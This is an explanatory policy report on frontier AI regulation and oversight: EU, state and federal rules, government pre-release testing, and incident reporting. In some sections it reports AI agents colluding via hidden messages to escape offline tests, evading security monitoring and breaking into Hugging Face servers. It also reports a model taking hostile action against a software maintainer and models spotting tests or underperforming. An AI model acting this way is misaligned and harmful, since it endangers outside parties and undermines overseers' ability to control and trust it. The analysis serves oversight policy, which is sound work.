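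In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

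The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no breach to punish, and it is less clear that Article 91 covers every question it asked. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers, even unintentionally, looks a lot like real-world testing. The Commission seems to have the better argument about the Act's purpose, but the wording supports its case less, and a court may have to decide.

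Any fine would probably take a long time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Lawfare recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, then against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The cases did convince platforms that the Commission would use its powers.

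Staffing may slow things further. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and they have to both write the questions and read the answers. Company insiders may help, since a tip about a missing test could save the office several rounds of letters. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for employees to report violations, and another for companies that build on a developer's model.

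### California's published and confidential filings

SB 53 relies much more on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework covers catastrophic-risk thresholds, the security of model weights, internal governance, and how the firm decides whether to use a model internally.

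The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Smaller developers give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

The third is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and they are exempt from public-records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

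The same text allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. The office's yearly public report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach only a few people in an emergency agency, who may have less experience of frontier AI than anyone else in government. The Legislature could fix this by adding the summaries to the list.

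Developers also have considerable control over what the summaries contain. The law sets no minimum length and no list of tests, so a firm could reduce a 200-page assessment to two cautiously worded pages. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar question about the published frameworks, and list how detailed these must be among the main choices California still has to make.

Fines are unlikely to ensure that companies file proper reports. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. However, the law does not clearly define how many violations one bad report contains, so the total could be higher.

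### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely, and both require a published framework and a transparency report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the main differences are that both states require large developers to keep an up-to-date state filing on their ownership and structure, both require incident reports sooner than California does, and Illinois adds independent audits. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

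New York amended its law in December 2025, so earlier descriptions of it are unreliable. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees it. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it should be better than an emergency agency at handling confidential corporate filings, though it has no more experience with AI. Illinois's SB 315 is now law too.

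The ownership filing could be useful because officials need to know which company is responsible for a model before they can question or fine that company. It could also help them tell whether a company meets the size thresholds in these laws, which count affiliates' revenue. California has no equivalent requirement.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of that proposal in June 2026. The draft also covered AI-related layoffs and government pressure on AI companies over content, and it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the sponsors had reason to try something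 narrower.

The July bill covers only frontier AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would publish a framework and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deployed a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models to the Under Secretary, including risks from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, far more than under any of the state laws unless a court counted many separate violations.

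In exchange, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules for companies that use AI. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. All three already exist, so Congress would need to clarify whether "new" obligations include those already in force. The June draft avoided this doubt by barring states from continuing or enforcing such laws.

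Trahan released a revised text on 19 November 2026 that would preserve stronger state rules. Congress had passed neither version by early December, and any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects of Trahan's text. President Trump could still veto it. He is unlikely to welcome a bill that protects state AI laws, since in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court.

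### One national rule or several state rules

A frontier model is the same in every state, so a second report on it usually adds work but no evidence. Companies must also track each state's definitions, deadlines and penalties, and they will have more to track if more states pass laws. Federal officials can compare a developer's report with classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, while state agencies mostly cannot. A single state can also end up setting policy for the whole country, because developers will often follow the strictest rule everywhere instead of adapting to each state.

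So far, though, the duplication is modest. Since New York and Illinois copied so much from California, a developer can write one framework and one transparency report and adapt them slightly for each state. SB 53 also includes a way to avoid reporting incidents twice. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal standard at least as strict as California's, and developers that declare they will follow it then count as complying with the state's rule. States could extend this approach to frameworks and transparency reports, which would remove most of the extra paperwork without a federal ban.

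The better argument for state rules is that federal ones may not last, as happened with President Biden's reporting duty. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but an administration can still leave posts empty or decline to enforce it. Because the July bill would not let officials lower the compute threshold, states could not fill the gap if federal coverage shrank. State attorneys general could help enforce only the duties that still exist.

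A national minimum that states can exceed is the safer choice while officials are still learning what to ask for, but someone has to decide which rule is stricter. If a state required a short report within three days and federal law required a detailed one within fifteen, neither would be plainly stricter. Congress could reduce such disputes by creating a single federal form, filed in one place, and letting states add questions to it. Developers would still dislike the extra questions, but they would no longer have to prepare several versions of the same answer.

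### What a developer can leave out

In Europe, redaction mainly affects the public, because the AI Office gets the full framework and model report. The published summaries can omit details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

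An invented passage shows how much depends on the editing. The confidential version of a model report contains these findings:

- The model helped novices complete a laboratory step that 19 out of 20 had failed without it.
- Attackers got past the biology filter in 3% of attempts, mostly by spreading one question over several conversations.

In the public version, the developer writes that the model gives "some help" with laboratory work and that attacks on the filter "rarely" succeeded. The developer was right to remove the attackers' method, which others could copy. But the 3% figure is very important for judging the safeguard and would be of little use to an attacker. The comparison with novices is just as harmless without the name of the step. A good public version would keep both numbers, mark the two removals, and state which outside body had seen the full text.

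The FRONTIER Act would add "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted reasons for redaction. A narrow reading would protect details such as the exact wording that triggers a filter, but a developer could read the phrase broadly and redact nearly everything about its safeguards, including how often they fail. The Under Secretary could prevent this by requiring developers to publish failure rates even when they hide how the safeguards work.

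European rules become stricter once the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission can then make a firm justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version of its documents with only the secrets removed, and briefly describe each removal, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A developer under investigation can ask to see the evidence against it, which might include documents from a rival or from a company its model attacked. The unredacted documents normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share them with their client.

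If a firm fails to mark its secrets or justify treating them as secret, the Commission may assume that the documents contain none. SB 53 has no such default. If a California developer redacted too much, the Attorney General would have to take it to court without having seen the redacted text.

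## Giving government testers access before release

A filed report is the developer's account of its own tests. To check it, a government has to run its own tests on the model, and for a closed model it needs access before launch. American and British officials get that access by agreement, while the European Commission has a legal power to demand it. The kind of access testers get affects what they can find out at least as much as how they get it does.

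### What access can mean

Testers with ordinary access use the model as a customer would, with every safeguard on. They can see how the finished product behaves and how hard its filters are to get past, but not what the model would do if the filters failed. If a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 2% with them, these testers see only the 2%. The 40% becomes the relevant figure once someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the safeguards.

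Testers therefore also want a version with the safeguards off. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff can test for risks involving biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and agents that would be hard to control at scale. These versions may still refuse some requests. If a model refuses one request in five, its score will understate its capabilities, so testers need to count refusals separately from failures.

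Customers may see only a summary of a model's written reasoning. Testers who can read the full text may notice that the model treated a task as a possible test or passed it by looking up the answer, although some models can omit such details from their written reasoning.

The developer's own test data can save testers a lot of time. It includes the prompts and tools that drew out the best performance, the runs that failed, and the results left out of the published report. An agency with a month to test can start from what the developer learned in half a year. It can also check whether the developer reported the model's strongest results or chose more reassuring ones. But testers who rely too much on this material will probably miss whatever the developer missed.

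| Access | What testers can find | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the product behaves; how often attacks on its safeguards succeed | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Safeguards off | The model's dangerous abilities | Whether it held back on purpose |
| Reasoning visible | Signs that it suspected a test or cheated | Anything it did not write down |
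| Developer's test data | Weak elicitation; results left out of the report | Problems the developer never looked for |
| Further training, or the weights | Abilities that prompts alone do not bring out | How people will use the model after release |

The access in the last row is the most informative and the hardest to get. Testers who are allowed to train the model a little further can remove refusals themselves and make it harder for the model to underperform on purpose. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

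Practical limits, such as how many attempts testers can run at once, also affect what they can learn. Suppose each attempt at a hard cyber task takes eight hours and the developer lets the testers run 20 at once, or 60 a day. If setup takes the first week of a 30-day window, they can complete 1,380 attempts. If every attempt fails and the attempts are independent, the testers can put the success rate below about 0.2%. If the developer allows only two attempts at once, they complete 138 and can rule out only rates above about 2%. An agreement that promises "access" without mentioning such limits leaves the developer to decide how much the testers can learn.

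### How the American agreements grew

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover the other frontier developers.

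The other developers joined after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had already identified thousands of serious ones. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which puts the centre in charge of national-security assessments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

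None of these agreements is a contract. The Next Web notes that a company can withdraw at any time, and that one that discovers a dangerous ability could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. The centre's only leverage is the threat that refusing may lead to regulation, which is less credible under an administration that says it prefers light regulation.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at the research centre CSET, sees much less freedom in the arrangement. She describes it as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). A recent case supports her view. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. But The Next Web's point still holds for developers whose models have not yet alarmed anyone, and officials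 most need to see those developers' tests.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel, run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing it. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, although NIST's centre had been the government's tester of these models for two years.

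The agencies had to build the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA's director has to consult other officials before designating a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

Under the White House order, government testers can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, which comes before the public launch. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 March 2027, officials can start as early as 30 January. A developer could offer only a week and still be taking part. The order does not set a length for the partner stage, which is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems before attackers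 get similar tools.

The order provides for access only to covered models, but the NSA has to measure a model to know whether it is covered. Some testing, or at least some exchange of results, must therefore happen before the 30 days begin, and the order does not describe it.

Developers get some protection in return. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how officials may use the model. Section 3 also says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That clause applies only to Section 3, so it did not stop officials from using export controls later the same month. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue an agency that took too long or leaked what it learned.

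According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short. The agencies must also do the work within existing budgets.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. 高 reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been final.

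Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts open-weight models. This is presumably partly because officials can test an open model themselves once it is released. But nobody can recall released weights, so the case for testing before release is, if anything, stronger for open models.

On 7 August, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked who was taking part and what legal authority the programme had. It sued on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's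 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter of 30 October in detail. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One record is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

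These messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing individual customers for unreleased models more than a month before they had a finished framework. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which customers get the technology and which companies can release their products. The messages support the first part of that complaint. The order doesn't give the executive branch the power to choose which companies can release products, but the events of June show that it can find such a power outside the order.

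### The case for secrecy and the reply

The government withheld the records, saying that disclosure could gravely damage national security and citing a 2015 law that protects shared information about cyber threats. It also said that the partner names came from companies' confidential customer lists and that some records contained legal advice and internal deliberation.

Some of the arguments for secrecy are convincing. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game and keeps foreign intelligence services from learning what American officials consider an advanced attack. Naming the hospitals, banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would also give attackers a list of targets.

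The reason for keeping the framework itself secret is less clear. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so either someone has classified the framework since then or the government is stretching the exemption. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on this by early November. Officials have already shown the contents to more than ten companies. Without revealing any test questions, they could publish the timetable, the reviewing agencies, the limits on how they use a model and any way to contest a designation.

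Secrecy also affects competition. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for open models reduces this disadvantage for now, but a small company with a closed model has to plan its launch around rules it has not seen, although its largest rivals have read them.

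An article that Protect Democracy submitted with its motion warned that a process built on White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI, with no input from researchers or the public. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting, when they asked for the criteria and called for legislation instead of changing instructions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark will stay classified, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Both already have secure facilities and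 cybersecurity expertise, and neither takes money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

This is a practical proposal, and the second half would cost almost nothing. The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since the department that funds them also contains the NSA. They could probably tell the NSA that a test was badly designed, but would find it harder to resist White House pressure for a particular answer. An extra assessor would also use up part of a 30-day window, so it might be better for the centres to examine the benchmark once or twice a year than to review every model.

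### Who CAISI answers to

Until autumn 2026, the main reason to expect neutral results from CAISI was that it sat inside a technical agency some distance from the White House, but that distance has shrunk. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. The Associated Press's account of informal reporting to the White House came a month later.

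A White House official said the move was made because there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. This is plausible, since test results are of little use if they arrive after the decision. It also fits 高's account that the White House had put nobody in sole charge of AI oversight by August, and three senior officials were sharing the work.

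Still, the centre's recent history makes the critics' fears reasonable. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, according to ABC News, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

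There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell if someone does. The simplest remedy would be to publish a short summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, whatever the result. Staff could remove dangerous details, and a missing or late summary would at least prompt questions.

A lack of money limits the centre as much as politics does. The Next Web reported that the centre has fewer than 200 staff, but the real number must be well below 200 if $10 million a year is its only funding. With 200 staff, that would be $50,000 per person, with nothing left for computing.

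### British agreements and European powers

AISI also tests models by agreement, and developers can legally refuse. It has a much larger budget than CAISI, and it still publishes findings that developers may dislike, such as those on cheating.

The European Commission does not need a developer's agreement to test a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has demanded are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model, or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

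| Tester | Basis for access | When it can test | If the developer refuses | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | No legal penalty | $10 million a year |
| NSA and other agencies | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No penalty under the order | Existing budgets |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | No legal penalty | About eight times CAISI's budget |
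| EU AI Office | Article 92 of the AI Act | Mostly once the model is on the European market | A fine under the Act | 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July 2026 |

The European power is formally stronger but usually comes later. The Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, and under the first of the two grounds officials must try documents first, so Europeans could be using a model for months before an official evaluation began.

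Compulsion may also produce worse access. A developer that wants a good relationship with AISI has a reason to lend it engineers, explain which prompts work best and switch off the safeguards. One facing a possible fine will ask its lawyers what the request strictly requires, and might interpret "access through an API" as the version that every customer uses. The Commission would have to specify the kind of access it wanted, including which safeguards to remove and how many attempts to allow, and it would need people who know what to ask for. The enforcement unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Outside experts who do not work for the developers would help, if the office can find them.

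Voluntary access works well unless a developer has something to hide, in which case only the Commission has the legal power to require it. The main benefit of that power may be that it gives developers a reason to cooperate earlier, even if the Commission never uses it.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on when the model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

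Testers turn safeguards off to see what a model can do, and they give it real tools because testing it in isolation can't show how it would behave on the open internet. These conditions also make testing dangerous, and OpenAI's tests had led to a break-in at another company that same summer.

Testers can protect people outside the test by cutting the model off from the internet and giving it a copy of the outside world to work in, but a model can more easily recognise a copy as a test. AISI encountered this problem when it replayed the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In the same replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce its attacks.

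One compromise is to allow internet access but have a person or a separate program approve anything the model sends out. This slows the test, so testers can make fewer attempts in a 30-day window. The delay seems worthwhile for any model that has already shown it can break into real systems. Governments should also report their own testing accidents. The laws on AI incidents place that duty on developers, and a government that asks firms to admit their failures has little justification for keeping quiet about its own. AISI did publish an account of this accident.

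### Proposals to make testing compulsory

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models. Congress would first give the centre a permanent legal basis, funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the centre had enough expertise, its staff would evaluate each of these models before public release, assessing dangerous abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. They could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline set in law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

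Fatima Faisal Khan's markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology concentrates on this deadline. The duty weakens when the centre is busy, because a model that its staff have no time to test is released untested. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She doubts that publicity and later lawsuits are enough for the worst risks, since neither can undo a catastrophe. She is also concerned that CAISI would develop its methods with the firms it tests, which would let those firms help decide what counts as dangerous.

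An extension would help with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage of testing capacity. Suppose an evaluation takes six weeks and the centre has two teams, so it can finish about 17 a year. If five developers each release six covered models a year, there are 30 to test. Under OpenAI's rule, 13 of them would be released untested. With an extension, those 13 would wait, and the queue would grow by 13 every year. The centre would need more teams, or the right to choose which models get a full evaluation and which get a brief one. Khan thinks the roughly $100 million a year implied by the House's June draft would cover computing fairly easily, but that it would be harder to pay for experts who could earn far more in industry.

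OpenAI's deadline does guard against an agency blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing its report, a veto that nobody would have to justify or defend in court. That danger is greater now that the testers are moving closer to a White House that has been in open dispute with one of the main developers. Anthropic was willing to take the risk when, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

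Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a larger role for testing than OpenAI wants. NIST would set safety standards, and models subject to them would undergo "continuous" testing by government and outside groups, as well as independent audits. The standards would address open-source models, which the White House framework leaves out.

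Continuous testing makes sense given how developers now work. Within months of passing an evaluation, a model may have new tools, different filters and many more agents running on it. But continuous testing would need more staff than a single evaluation before launch, so Cantwell's framework would run into OpenAI's capacity problem sooner.

A committee aide suggested dividing the work by expertise. Government would test whether models can help with biological and nuclear weapons, where it has secret knowledge, and outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Expertise is already divided roughly this way. After July, whoever tests for escapes will also need a very secure place to do it.

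The framework has no legislative text yet. The aide said that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell may soon be able to lead those negotiations, since the Democrats' win in November puts her in line to chair the committee.

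## Reporting incidents

Evaluations help officials estimate what a model might do, but officials also need to know when a model has done harm or come close to it. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. American and European reporting laws would have treated these cases quite differently.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

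In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and use it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity took the service down. The security team rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed.

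Starting on 10 July, AI agents stuck on a very hard hacking test went looking for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. The company had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

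An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had announced a separate escape on 20 July, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later said its agents had compromised four outside services.

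OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that review. In six of the runs, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on, whereas a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

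| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest event | Agents reached the internet in May; Hugging Face break-in began around 10 July | Break-ins from April |
| Developer understood what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the victims | 21 July, for Hugging Face | 27 July; it had not yet reached one of the three |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies told the victims within three days of working out what had happened, but most of the delay came earlier. OpenAI had seen the first signs almost eight weeks before, and Anthropic had held records of some of its break-ins for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

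### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. Hugging Face did all three in one week, publishing what it had learned, reporting the attack to law enforcement, and rebuilding the machines the agents had taken over.

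One mistake is to let sharing information with other firms trigger a duty to report. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that its agents have started leaving each other messages. If a regulator can later use that warning to show when the developer first knew of an incident, the developer's lawyers will tell staff to stop sending warnings.

It is also a mistake to set a reporting deadline that only a finished investigation could meet. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after it identified the breach. A regulator that had required the root cause within three days would have received a guess. A first report should contain only what the firm knows by the deadline, and the firm should be able to correct it later.

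Lawmakers can also require reports without ensuring that anyone acts on them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report a developer sends, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but the reporting section does not require it to help contain the incident. Hugging Face's experience suggests how an agency could help. The company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. An agency could arrange with developers in advance for verified victims to bypass those filters, since this would be hard to negotiate during an attack.

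The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. Its distinction is still useful, and its warning about response capacity applies to agencies at least as much as to firms.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. SB 53 counts unauthorised access or loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act text omits.

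Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares New York's amended act with California's law. The New York act uses the same definition of an incident but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting one.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, directly or indirectly: death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and a model copying itself to an outside system.

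| Event | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | Only if someone dies or is hurt | Yes |
| Actual harm | Yes, including one death or serious injury | Only from a catastrophic risk | Only from a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | If it leads to a listed harm or breach | Only if someone dies or is hurt | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer | Not by itself | Yes, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition |
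| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies to signatories | California in force; New York from 1 January 2027 | Bill |

The American reporting category for deception excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, so a developer does not have to report a model that lies during such a test.

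The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it cost close to $1 billion, so deception is the only SB 53 reporting category that could apply. According to The Next Web, an assessment by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks. But OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to pass a test, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report to California.

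The FRONTIER Act would cover OpenAI's case much more clearly than Anthropic's, since OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and did things that nobody had asked for. Claude was doing its assigned task in an environment that people had connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The bill does not define "loss of control", so officials would have to decide whether a model is out of control when it follows incorrect instructions and attacks the wrong target.

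### A worked example: stolen weights

On Monday 11 January 2027, a developer discovers that someone copied the weights of one of its frontier models the previous Wednesday. The developer sells the model in Europe and the United States and has signed the EU code. Nobody has been hurt so far. For comparison, the table treats the July text of the FRONTIER Act as if it were already law.

| Regime | Whom the developer tells | By when | First report |
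|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Thursday 14 January | Date, why the event qualifies, any link to internal use, and whatever else the rules require |
| EU Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Saturday 16 January | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and what it recommends officials do |
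| RAISE Act | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No duty yet | – |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty yet | – |

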